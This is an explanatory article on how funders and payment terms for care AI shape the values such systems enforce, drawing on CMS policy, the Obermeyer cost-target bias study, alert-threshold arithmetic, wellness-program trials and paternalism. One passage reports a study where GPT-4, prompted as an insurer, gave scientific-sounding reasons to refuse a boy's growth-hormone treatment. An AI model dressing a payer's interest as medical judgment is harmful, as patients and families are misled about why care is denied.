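# How the funder of care AI shapes the values built into it

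## Who pays for care AI, and on what terms

Care AI is software, or a device that runs software, that monitors, advises, assists or makes decisions about people who are ill, disabled or old. It includes a home blood-pressure monitor if an algorithm analyzes its readings and suggests a change of dose. It also includes companion robots, typically tabletop devices that chat with an older person living alone, remind them about their pills and can alert a relative. Models that review medical claims are care AI too, even though patients may never hear of them. Such a model estimates whether an insurer should pay for an operation, and if the estimate is wrong, the patient may not get the operation.

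The people who receive care from AI often don't pay for it. Insurers, governments and hospitals pay for much of it, families and individuals buy some, and advertisers can pay for products that look free. Payment terms also vary: one company may earn a fee for every month of monitoring, while another earns a share of the hospital costs it prevents. The two may sell nearly the same software, but whether or not they tune it differently, these terms give them reason to.

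### Five roles

People who talk about "the customer" for care AI often blur five roles. The funder pays for the system. The buyer chooses it and signs the contract. The operator sets up and runs the system, which includes deciding how bad a reading must be before anyone gets a warning. The user handles the device or acts on its output. The person cared for is the one whose health, safety or daily life the system acts on.

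The funder, buyer, operator, user and person cared for can all be different parties. For example, a man of 80 with dementia and high blood pressure might have Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. Medicare is the funder because it pays for his blood pressure monitoring. His medical practice, the buyer, chose the system, and an outside company operates it. His daughter is the user, since she puts the cuff on his arm each morning and reads the messages on her phone. The man is the person cared for, and he may have had no say in any of these arrangements.

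Outside operators are common enough in remote monitoring to have drawn the attention of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. Landi (2026) reported in *CMS finalizes steeper Medicare physician pay cuts for 2027* that CMS moved ahead with restrictions on these operators in November 2026 but dropped its plan to apply them immediately.

One party can also fill several roles. A 70-year-old who buys herself a watch that detects falls is the funder, buyer, user and person cared for, but not the operator. A private insurer that builds its own claims model is the funder, buyer and operator. Medicare has split those roles in WISeR, a six-state pilot in which technology companies review certain claims using AI and clinicians, according to RISE's *From pilots to paychecks*.

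Distinguishing these roles matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the monitor sends no alert while the man's blood pressure climbs. The operator chose the alert threshold, perhaps to please a practice that was tired of false alarms because Medicare paid it nothing extra for answering them. Taxpayers and people who pay premiums supply the funder's money, but they don't set the terms.

### What triggers the payment

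A payment basis is the event or quantity that triggers a payment. Under fee-for-service, each billable service, such as a visit, a test or a month of monitoring, triggers a payment. Under capitation, a clinic or health system receives a fixed sum per person per period, however much care that person uses. Under share-of-savings payment, the payee receives a portion of the spending it prevents, which must be estimated because care that didn't happen can't be observed. Under outcome-tied payment, the payer pays in full only if measured health results reach an agreed level, such as a blood pressure below a set number.

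Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with high blood pressure. New software brings the condition under control in 100 more of them, and each of those 100 then needs two fewer visits a year. Each visit costs $100.

- Under fee-for-service the clinic loses 200 visits, or $20,000 of income, for having done well.
- Under capitation its income stays the same, and it saves whatever those 200 visits would have cost to provide.
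- If the clinic still bills for visits but also gets 30% of the savings, it loses $20,000 and gets $6,000 back. One prevented stroke changes the sum. If the stroke would have cost the insurer $50,000, the clinic's share rises to $21,000 and it comes out $1,000 ahead.
- Under an outcome-tied contract that replaces visit fees and holds back $200 per patient until the readings are on target, the 100 successes release $20,000.

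The health gain is the same in every case, but different parties have a financial reason to want it. In the share-of-savings case, who has that reason depends on a single stroke and on whether the insurer agrees that the software prevented it.

Three other ways of paying for care AI matter outside the clinic. With a fixed public budget, a government gives an agency or hospital a set sum for the year, so buying a monitor for one person leaves less for the next. With a subscription, a consumer or family pays monthly, and the seller loses income if they cancel. With advertising, a third party pays to reach the user, and the operator earns more when people spend more time with the product or when it has more information about them. The payer also affects which privacy rules apply. Products that companies sell directly to consumers, without billing insurance, generally fall outside HIPAA, the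 main US health privacy law, even when they collect sensitive health data, as the Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out to the US health department in February.

A hospital is a more complicated case because it pays for software on one basis and earns its income on another. It might pay a flat yearly license fee but earn most of its income from billable visits. Both matter, because the hospital judges the software's cost by the fee and its value by its effect on those visits.

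| Funder | Usual payment basis | If the person's health improves | If the person's health worsens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Collects a premium per member; pays clinics mostly fee-for-service, some capitation | Pays fewer claims, but loses the later savings if the member moves to another insurer | Pays more claims, until it raises premiums or the member leaves |
| State | Fixed public budget, or fee-for-service through public insurance such as Medicare | Spends less on hospital and long-term care, sometimes years later and in another department's budget | Spends more, and usually can't drop the person |
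| Hospital | Pays for software from its own budget; earns mostly fee-for-service | Loses billable visits and stays; saves money under capitation | Bills for more care; bears the extra cost under capitation |
| Consumer | Purchase price or subscription | Gains the health itself, and may stop paying | Bears the illness and a share of the bills |

The table covers only money, except in the consumer's row. Doctors in a fee-for-service hospital want their patients to get well, and an incentive to do otherwise does not prove that anyone acts on it.

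### One illness under three levels of automation

In May 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US organization that assesses health technology, gathered executives from health systems, insurers, technology developers and investment firms, along with academics and federal officials, to work out how well these payment bases would suit AI. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. PHTI published the conclusions in July in *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026). It used high blood pressure as the test case because the outcome is easy to measure and the treatments work, yet fewer than one in four American adults with the condition have it under control.

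Without AI, the patient writes down readings at home and brings them to a visit, where a clinician reviews them and adjusts the medication. Fee-for-service suits this well, and PHTI rates the fit as good. The clinician does all the thinking, the fee roughly tracks the clinician's time, and the hours in a day limit how much anyone can bill.

Assistive AI monitors a patient's readings between visits and drafts dose changes, which a clinician must approve. PHTI rates its fit with fee-for-service as partial. Much of the useful work now happens between appointments, where fee-for-service pays little. Payers could adapt existing billing codes to cover a clinician's supervision of the software, but the clinician's time would remain the bottleneck. Total spending also rises if the software shortens appointments but the fee stays the same, because the practice can see more patients with less effort.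 One clinician at the workshop hoped to get past assistive AI because it "just ends up dropping more work on clinicians", who could spend that time on billable visits.

Autonomous AI analyzes the readings and sends the dose change to the patient with little involvement from a clinician. PHTI rates the fit as poor in this case. A fee that once covered twenty minutes of a nurse's time becomes almost all profit when the only cost is a little computing, and the supply of nurses no longer limits how often the operator can bill. PHTI expects new billing codes for autonomous AI to make this worse unless the price is low and depends on results.

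It is debatable how close autonomous care AI is. Utah is testing AI-enabled prescription refills, but Jesse Ehrenfeld, a past president of the American Medical Association, argued that even some refills need a doctor's judgment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks*. The clinical evidence PHTI cites is also stronger for assistive tools, which have been tested in randomized trials, though one of those trials, from 2008, tested a much older kind of computerized advice. For autonomous AI, PHTI cites a 24-week pilot with no comparison group, in which the software coached people on lifestyle but did not change their drugs.

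Under capitation, a clinic has a fixed income, so it gains by replacing visits with cheap software. The workshop's participants thought this incentive was right but too weak, and they thought the same of pay-for-performance, a broad label for service fees that a payer adjusts for quality or financial results. A clinic has to retrain staff and redesign its work before it sees any return. It usually deals with several insurers that pay on different terms, so it can't sensibly rebuild its care around the few patients with capitated coverage. When a patient's blood pressure falls after months of messages, drug changes and appointments, nobody can say how much of the saving one piece of software produced. Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, had some of these problems with a remote program in which algorithms guided treatment and pharmacists supervised staff without clinical licenses.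 PHTI reports promising outcomes but says the program was hard to expand, partly for lack of a lasting source of payment.

PHTI supports the point about weak incentives with a survey of 276 organizations in accountable care contracts, which make a group of providers responsible for the total cost of its patients' care. Only a third had adopted digital technology for a common chronic condition. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the survey was about treatment for opioid addiction and was published in 2023.

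The participants proposed paying for results, with rates that start high enough to attract adopters and fall as costs drop and evidence builds up. They recognized that if the rate is too low, providers will avoid the technology or use it only for patients on whom it is profitable. These are the views of informed people, some of whom sell or invest in clinical AI, and nobody has yet compared the good, partial and poor ratings with actual spending. In October, PHTI published a broader plan covering evidence, coverage, payment and delivery (Pennic, 2026, *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*). The argument about fee-for-service still seems hard to refute, because it needs only two premises, that the fee reflects labor and that the software uses hardly any.

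### American payment at the end of 2026

Most AI does not fit the benefit categories that Congress wrote into Medicare law, and Medicare doesn't pay for it separately. The Food and Drug Administration had authorized more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices by July 2025. Yet according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, only three AI tools covered by Medicare reached more than 10,000 patients each between 2018 and 2023, and use was much higher in wealthier, metropolitan areas. Those counts are now three years old, and better ones are hard to find because no public database tracks billing for AI and many billing codes don't separate it from ordinary services.

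In July 2026, CMS took a step toward paying for software directly by proposing a category called "software as a medical service", which includes certain algorithm-based diagnostic and decision-support tools. CMS argued that its payment systems were built around traditional services and laboratory tests and could not value software consistently, according to the College of American Pathologists' *CMS proposes new payment framework for diagnostic software* (2026). The proposal was part of the yearly rule on what Medicare pays hospitals for outpatient care. The law firm Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* describes it as an interim policy, and Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026) notes that CMS promised it would offer a fuller plan the following year.

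Muoio (2026) reported in *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* that CMS finalized the outpatient rule in the first week of November. Medicare recognized software as a medical service for payment purposes that same month, according to Bettelheim (2026) in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*, but officials are still deciding what some of these services are worth and are asking the industry for advice.

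Also in November, CMS issued an eight-page roadmap for AI in clinical care. It proposes outcome-based payment for AI that manages chronic disease, screens people, helps prevent illness or coaches them on lifestyle. Some of this payment could come through ACCESS, a Medicare program that pays digital health companies based on patients' results. CMS had already extended ACCESS to more chronic conditions in September (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*). CMS would also work with states to try new payment structures in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The roadmap does not require anyone to adopt AI. Lower-risk uses would come first, and systems would get more autonomy as evidence supported it. The proposed test of safety and effectiveness is "better than today", which compares AI with the delays and errors of current care rather than with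 an ideal.

Within one month, Medicare opened a way to pay for software as a service and proposed paying for AI by its results. These methods can coexist because a payer can price a single task, such as reading a scan, while managing someone's blood pressure goes on for years and has no natural unit except the result. Care that falls between these cases is harder to pay for. The administration wants to extend ACCESS to primary care, Bettelheim reports, but PHTI singles out primary care as a place where outcome-based payment is hard to apply, because patients there have several conditions and see several providers. Most of the money is still paid by volume. *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, warned in September that AI would "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs before it lowered them, though he thought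 the long-term savings were worth it.

Countries that fund care through taxes or social insurance face a different version of the problem. In England, general taxation pays for most of the National Health Service, which covers residents for life, so preventing a stroke now can save the same funder money twenty years later. An American insurer may lose that saving when a member changes jobs and plans. But public funding rarely comes from a single budget. English local councils pay for much of the home help and residential care that older people need, subject to a means test, so a council that buys a fall detector may save money for the health service but not for itself. Germany relies on sickness funds, non-profit insurers that collect contributions from wages. Since 2020 German doctors have been able to prescribe approved health apps, which the funds must reimburse. Because app makers are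 paid for each prescription, the funds have reason to worry about the number of prescriptions.

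## How a payment rule becomes a value in the system

A payment rule affects the person cared for only through something concrete, such as a software setting or the lack of a product that nobody would pay for. The result may be a built-in value, which is a lasting ranking of outcomes that the system's design enforces. Suppose a fall detector phones a woman's daughter whenever it senses a possible fall. Its designers have ranked fast help above an undisturbed evening. That ranking lasts until someone changes the settings, and the design enforces it by making the call whether or not the woman would have wanted it that time.

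The values built into a system can differ from its developer's stated aims. A company can sincerely promise to protect older people's independence and still sell a detector that assigns no penalty to unnecessary calls. The promise matters to the person being monitored only if it changes when the detector triggers a call.

A built-in value is also different from an error. If the detector mistakes a dropped book for a fall, a better sensor solves the problem. But even a perfect sensor would report that the user slid off the sofa when she wasn't hurt and didn't want her daughter to know. As a rough test, if the user would lose out even when the system did its assigned job perfectly, the problem is the job it was assigned.

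### The training target

The target is the quantity that a model learns to predict, and every later setting depends on it. One well-documented case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems and insurers use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the US each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually full access to one of these tools, including its inputs, target and scores, along with records of what later happened to the patients.

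The study included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All were covered by risk-based contracts, under which a health system generally loses money if its patients' care is too expensive. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. The hospital used that prediction as a measure of medical need.

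The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified people for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia.

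The gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers to seeing a doctor, distrust of the health system, and the way some doctors treat Black patients. A spending forecast therefore makes people who get too little care look healthier than they are. To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

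Even a perfect forecast of spending would have left that gap in place, so the gap reflected a built-in value rather than a plain error. The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
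|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from total costs to chronic conditions reduces the spending captured by about a quarter and nearly doubles the Black share. A payer and a patient could agree on every fact in this table and still choose different rows.

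It is less clear how much of this the payment terms caused. A health system with risk-based contracts wants to know which patients will be expensive, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable because saving money was one of the program's goals. But the developers may have chosen cost for convenience, since claims list it to the dollar while health has no single measure. Even then, payment has some influence, since claims data exist only because insurers pay by the claim.

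### The alert threshold

A model that produces a probability still needs a rule for when to act on it. Suppose a home monitor estimates the probability p that an older man is heading for a medical emergency. An alert when nothing is wrong costs C_false, and silence when something is wrong costs C_miss. Count a correct alert and a correct silence as costing nothing. The expected cost of alerting is then (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of silence is p × C_miss. Alerting is cheaper when

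(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_miss), and dividing by the sum in brackets gives the rule:

**act if p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)**

Suppose a false alarm costs the operator 10, for a nurse's phone call, and a missed emergency costs 990. The threshold is then 10/1,000, or 1%. A false alarm also affects the man, who may wake at 3 a.m. to a stranger's voice or take an ambulance ride he didn't need. Counting that as another 90 raises C_false to 100 and the threshold to 100/1,090, or about 9%. If his risk tonight is 5%, the same model sends an alert at the first threshold but not at the second.

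Leaving out a cost can also produce too few alerts. Imagine an operator that pays 10 for each false alarm but only 90 for a missed emergency, because an insurer covers the rest of the hospital bill. Its alert threshold is 10/100, or 10%, so the same 5% risk goes unreported. A financial motive can therefore lead a system either to watch people too closely or to neglect them, depending on whose costs are left out of the calculation.

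The rule is simplified because it leaves out the 90 for disturbing the man in a real emergency. Including it moves the threshold from about 9% to 10%. The rule also assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. If the model gives people a 5% chance of an emergency and the true rate is 15%, the operator will stay silent when it should act.

The figure of 90 doesn't appear in any claims database, unlike a nurse's wages. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) traces the underlying idea to the 1950s, when pioneers of medical decision analysis began separating the probability of an outcome from its utility, meaning how good or bad it is for someone. Researchers can measure utility with methods such as the standard gamble, in which a person chooses between living with a condition for certain and taking a gamble that brings either normal health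 or death. The interviewer varies the odds until the person has no preference, and those odds give the utility. This takes time, so analysts usually use population surveys instead, which may not reflect the preferences of the man with the monitor.

Some operators skip this calculation. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied set its cutoff at a percentile, so the same share of patients would qualify even if everyone's health got worse.

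### Defaults and instructions

In that hospital, patients with scores above the 97th percentile were put forward for enrollment automatically, while those above the 55th were referred to their primary care doctor, who could consider enrolling them. The doctors could in principle have corrected for the algorithm's bias, but human review did little to change the result. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with the same scores, and 29.2% if it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions. Practical rules, such as which clinic a patient used, also affected enrollment, so the doctors' own influence is hard to isolate.

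Large language models, which generate text from written instructions, also have defaults. If the instructions don't specify whose side to take, the model's advice reflects its training data and the people who rated its answers. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI used only about 40 contractors to refine InstructGPT, an early model of this kind.

An operator can override such a default by typing a sentence. Isaac Kohane, a Harvard professor of biomedical informatics and one of Yu's co-authors, has illustrated this with a case from their article. A 14-year-old boy is at the 10th percentile for height, with no known cause. His growth hormone test score is 8, below the normal cutoff of 10 in the US but above the cutoff of 7 in many other countries. Treatment would mean two years of daily injections and might add two centimeters to his height, or nothing. The researchers gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's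 leading model, the same details each time and asked it to respond as the treating physician, the insurance company and the boy's parents. As a pediatric endocrinologist it recommended the hormone, and as an insurance representative it gave scientific reasons for refusing it, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025).

This is one case and one model, now old, and it doesn't show that any insurer writes such instructions. The result is not very surprising, since a lawyer could also argue either side on request, but it is troubling because both answers look like medical judgment. The parents would see the refusal but not the instruction behind it. Kohane thinks even a 3% fall in authorization rates across the system could redirect billions of dollars.

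Kohane has since tested how well examples can steer models. He took 200 pairs of simulated patients, decided which of each pair should come first, and gave the same choices to GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. All three did well on easy pairs but agreed with him much less when both patients had acute needs. He then showed the models some of his own decisions to guide them. GPT-4 moved closer to his judgment, while Claude moved away from both his judgment and its own earlier answers. Kohane was the only judge, and he didn't ask the models to take a payer's side. Still, the result suggests that an operator who tries to instill its values in a model may instill different ones.

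Developers publish rules on what operators may tell a model to do, which somewhat limits this channel. An advertiser could use the same technique to get its product recommended.

### Products nobody builds

Payment also influences which systems get built, so the range of products on sale can favor some needs over others. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues, 2022) describes the economic value of an AI service as an important constraint throughout its development. Abràmoff develops medical AI, a conflict of interest that the article discloses.

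Abràmoff and colleagues propose a minimum price per patient for AI. If a payer now spends v_c on each patient who gets a service, and a fraction c of those who need it get it, the price should be at least v_c × c. Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes need a yearly eye exam, half of them get one, and each exam costs $100. The payer spends $50,000. For the same money, it could pay $50 each for an automated exam that reaches all 1,000. A company that can recover its development costs at $50 has a reason to build the product. Abràmoff and colleagues think developers couldn't survive if the payer offered only the cost of running the software once more, which might be a few dollars.

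Where a payment applies matters as much as its size. In 2022, Medicare's add-on payment for new technology covered up to 65% of the cost for three years, but only for hospital inpatients. Software that detects strokes and software that guides heart ultrasounds had qualified, but a tool for people at home could not. ACCESS, the Medicare program that pays for results, has relatively low rates, which PHTI expects to push companies toward highly automated products.

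Harvard Magazine reports that nearly three-quarters of the AI applications the Food and Drug Administration had cleared for clinical use by 2025 were in radiology. Kohane worries that hospitals with thin margins will favor AI that improves billing or expands their high-revenue specialties. But scans are also already digital, and reading them depends on recognizing patterns, which software does well. Primary care is harder to automate, whoever pays. The radiology figure fits both explanations, and we can't tell from a count of finished products how many ideas developers gave up on for lack of a payer.

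### The argument, premise by premise

These channels show how payment could affect a system. The claim that it regularly does so rests on an argument with four premises:

1. A payment basis rewards some metric.
2. Buyers choose systems that do well on that metric.
3. Developers and operators tune systems to it.
4. In some cases the metric departs from the goals of the person cared for.

If all four hold, the system will give up the person's goals for the metric in those cases, even if nobody intended it.

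**Premise 1** is true of most contracts, but some reward very little. A flat yearly license fee gives the seller no reason to pursue any particular result beyond keeping the customer. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why such weak incentives can be sensible. In one of their examples, critics of a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores argued that a fixed wage would be better, because teachers paid by scores would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

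A simple version of their model supports the critics. A worker divides effort between a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured one, t₂. The worker earns a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of t₁, and the strain of working depends only on total effort, t₁ + t₂. Because both tasks are equally tiring and only t₁ earns a bonus, even a small bonus leads the worker to put all effort into t₁. Without the bonus, a worker who is willing to do some work for the fixed wage alone has no reason to favor either task and can divide the effort as the employer asks. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes with it for effort.

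Suppose a company earns a bonus for each patient whose blood pressure is on target, but nothing for asking whether the pills make the patient dizzy. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that the company will stop asking. The theory fits people better than software in one respect, because software doesn't tire and asking might take it almost no effort. But engineers' time and nurses' attention are still limited, and with a given AI model, an operator can't raise the alert threshold to avoid false alarms without missing more emergencies. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that aren't to different people. In this case, someone with no stake in the bonus would ask about the dizziness.

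**Premise 2** is less certain. The survey that PHTI cited gives some reason to doubt that accountable care organizations are eager to buy technology that keeps patients healthy at lower cost, even though they can gain by doing so. For *Provision of Digital Health Technologies for Opioid Use Disorder Treatment*, Miller-Rosales, Morden and colleagues (2023) contacted 505 organizations with accountable care contracts in 2021 and 2022, and 276 responded. About 27% used remote therapy or symptom tracking for opioid addiction, 15% used online peer support and 9% used software to supplement behavioral therapy. Only 34% used any of the three. Most of those with remote therapy only referred patients elsewhere for it.

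The organizations that adopted the technology often already had more resources. About 75% of them had an addiction specialist, compared with 19% of the others. They seem to have added technology to their existing staff instead of using it as a cheaper substitute, which we wouldn't expect if they were simply trying to save money. A former executive of an accountable care organization told PHTI's workshop that clinicians resisted changing how they worked even though the incentives favored it.

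The survey covered only one illness and asked about apps and telehealth, not AI as such. It didn't include organizations outside accountable care, so it can't show whether a third is high or low. Many accountable care contracts also leave ordinary fee-for-service payments in place, which weakens the incentive to save.

Abràmoff and colleagues argue that payment greatly influences what providers adopt. They cite the growth of telemedicine during the COVID-19 pandemic, when insurers paid for it under a wider range of conditions. But patients were also avoiding clinics at the time, so the example doesn't show how much of the growth was due to payment. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that poor payment can prevent providers from adopting a product, but good payment isn't enough unless staff want to use it.

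The algorithm that predicted costs gives some support to Premise 3. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used risk algorithms, including that one, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A developer who wanted a good score therefore had reason to train on cost. Yet nonprofit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools, so the practice wasn't limited to companies selling to insurers.

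The manufacturer was also willing to change its target. When Obermeyer and colleagues shared their results, the company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the company, unpaid, on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The company would probably have resisted more if payment had made the old target hard to change, although the new target still included cost.

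Mixed payment is a more serious objection to this premise. When a clinic's insurers pay on different terms, it isn't obvious which insurer's terms the clinic would tune a system to suit. Doctors faced the same problem long before AI. In *How Do Doctors Behave When Some (But Not All) of Their Patients...*, Glied and Zivin (2000) analyzed 68,624 privately paid visits to 2,425 American practices between 1993 and 1996, comparing patients in health maintenance organizations (HMOs), a type of insurer that tries to limit spending on care, with other private patients.

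The length of a visit depended on the practice, not on the patient's own insurance. Visits were 1.45 minutes shorter, or nearly 8%, in a practice where half the patients were in HMOs than in one with no HMO patients. But within a practice, HMO patients got as much time as anyone else. Glied and Zivin suggest this is because doctors find it hard to schedule appointments of different lengths.

Doctors did treat patients differently in other respects. The study estimated that in a practice with hardly any HMO patients, an HMO patient got roughly 6% fewer tests and 12% fewer medications than a similar private patient. Those gaps almost vanished where HMO patients made up half the practice. The data are 30 years old and don't record whether a doctor received a fixed sum or a fee, but they suggest that mixed payment weakens incentives but doesn't remove them.

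If a clinic sets one alert threshold for everybody, the threshold will work like visit length, and a patient may live with a setting that mostly reflects other people's insurance. There is randomized evidence that payment rules can spread this way. *The Spillover Effects of a Nationwide Medicare Bundled Payment Reform*, a summary from the research center J-PAL, describes a reform that Medicare introduced in only some areas. The reform set a single price for a whole episode of treatment only for patients in traditional Medicare, but it changed care by a similar amount for patients in private Medicare plans. So treating patients alike may extend a payment rule to people it was never meant for.

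Software could also make it easier to treat patients differently based on their insurance. A doctor can't easily run two appointment schedules, but a program can apply a different threshold for each insurer with little extra work. The algorithm in the Obermeyer study already used insurance type to predict spending. Nothing in the study suggests that the hospital set different cutoffs for different insurers, but the practical obstacle that kept visits the same length would not have prevented it from doing so.

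**Premise 4** is hard to deny because it requires only some cases, though their number will vary with the metric. A payer and a patient both want the patient's blood pressure under control, and they disagree only if, say, he would accept a slightly higher reading to avoid feeling dizzy. Cost was also a fair guide to illness on average, but it understated how sick people were when their illnesses had not led to enough bills. An overall accuracy figure would not have revealed this. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing how sick patients with the same score were, and a buyer could request the same comparison before signing a contract.

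## Paternalism and the payer's interest: evidence from wellness programs

A payer whose interests differ from a patient's can still claim to act for the patient's good. An employer that wants its staff to have their blood pressure checked every year will usually say it cares about their health. That may well be true, but healthy staff also cost less to insure. Wellness programs, in which employers or insurers encourage healthy behavior and often reward it, are useful for studying these mixed motives because large randomized trials have tracked both health and spending. The programs are also close forerunners of the AI health coaches that employers and insurers now pay for.

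### What counts as paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices without their consent, for their own good. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, breaks this into three conditions:

1. The act limits the person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The person hasn't consented to it.
3. Whoever does it has no reason except a belief that it will benefit the person.

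Suppose a woman locks her father's front door at night because he wanders and might get hurt. If he hasn't agreed to it, she meets all three conditions. She meets the second even if he doesn't know about the lock, since he can't accept or refuse something he is unaware of. But if she locks the door only so that she can sleep, she is controlling him for her own benefit, which isn't paternalism.

Soft and hard paternalists disagree about when such interference is justified. Dworkin uses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge, who speaks only Japanese and can't understand a warning. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he still wanted to. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even if he knows.

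The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized a milder form of paternalism, which they call libertarian paternalism. It relies on nudges, which are ways of presenting choices that predictably influence what people do without removing any option or making it much cheaper or more expensive. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, and Sunstein also counts reminders and warnings. Dworkin doubts that nudges are paternalistic, because a warning label doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty. He thinks "benevolence" would describe the idea just as well.

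Under this definition, a phone reminder to take a walk is a nudge, but charging people who don't walk $1,000 more in insurance premiums is not. The software might send the same message in both cases.

Dworkin's third condition separates paternalism from control that serves the payer. A hospital that keeps a patient in bed who can walk steadily, because it would lose money if she fell, is protecting its budget, even if the nurse tells her it is for her own good. Most real cases are less clear, and Dworkin asks whether requiring a single motive is too strict. Insurers nearly always have mixed motives. A more useful test is whether a program follows the member's good or the insurer's savings when the two diverge.

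### An insurer that pays people to walk

Vitality, a program run by the South African insurance group Discovery, rewards members for exercise. *Incentives and physical activity* (Hafner, Pollard and van Stolk, 2018) describes how it worked in three countries. In the UK, a member earned 3 points for walking 7,000 steps in a day, 5 for 10,000 and 8 for 12,500. Twelve points in a week earned a cinema ticket and a coffee.

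Members could also get an Apple Watch for £29 and pay the rest over two years, in monthly payments that depended on how much they exercised. They paid £12.50 for a month with fewer than 40 points and nothing for a month with 160. The total ranged from £29 for a member who earned 160 points every month to £329, the ordinary retail price, for one who never reached 40.

This scheme isn't paternalism by Dworkin's definition, because members chose to join and never paid more for the watch than the shop price. Discovery also had a business reason for the scheme, since active members should make fewer claims. It was a trade that benefited both sides if the walking did members good.

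The payer's and the member's interests can still diverge. Imagine a member with a sore knee who has 152 points on the last day of the month. She must walk 12,500 steps to avoid paying £5, whereas a program designed around her health would reward her for resting. In the US and South Africa, the weekly target also rose for members who consistently met it, so a woman who was happy with her daily walk had to do more to earn the same reward. A weak paternalist, in Dworkin's terms, would help her get the amount of exercise she wants, while a strong paternalist would decide that she ought to want more.

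The rising target has a medical rationale as well as a financial one, and we can't tell from the rule alone which mattered more to Discovery. Vitality also rewarded health check-ups, which can lead to expensive treatment. This could reflect concern for members, but an insurer may also expect early treatment to save it money. Because motives are hard to establish, it helps to ask how the payer's finances change when a program doesn't make anyone healthier.

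### The Illinois trial

Workplace wellness programs cover more than 50 million American workers. In July 2016, Jones, Molitor and Reif invited 12,459 employees of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign to join a study, offering a $30 gift card for completing a survey (*What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, 2020). They randomly assigned 3,300 of the 4,834 employees who completed the survey to a treatment group, which could join a new wellness program called iThrive, and the other 1,534 to a control group, which could not.

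iThrive had the usual parts of such a program. Employees began with a health screening and an online questionnaire about their habits. Those who finished both could take a class or other activity each semester, on subjects such as weight management, tai chi or quitting smoking. They could do this in paid working time. The researchers also randomly varied the rewards: $0, $100 or $200 for the screening and questionnaire, and $25 or $75 for each activity. In the first year a person who did everything earned between $50 and $350. The program ran for a second year with smaller rewards.

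Participation was high for a program of this kind. In the first year, 56% of the treatment group completed the screening and questionnaire, 27% finished a fall activity and 22% finished a spring one. But after a year, only two of the 42 outcomes that Jones and colleagues examined had changed. More people in the treatment group said they had ever had a health screening, and more believed that management cared about health and safety. The second effect had faded by the following year.

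Medical spending averaged $580 a month in the treatment group and $569 in the control group, a difference well within chance. Records that didn't depend on anyone's memory, including card swipes at the campus gyms and the results of a local marathon and its shorter races, showed no effect either. After 30 months, the program still had no significant effect on spending, gym visits, sick leave, promotions or whether people kept their jobs.

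The trial doesn't prove that iThrive lost money. When the researchers limited the influence of a few very large bills, the first-year results were consistent with a saving of about $250 per person in the treatment group, more than the program's cost of $152 per person, not counting paid time off. The results did rule out the return reported in an influential 2010 review, which found that medical spending fell by $3.27 for every dollar spent on wellness programs.

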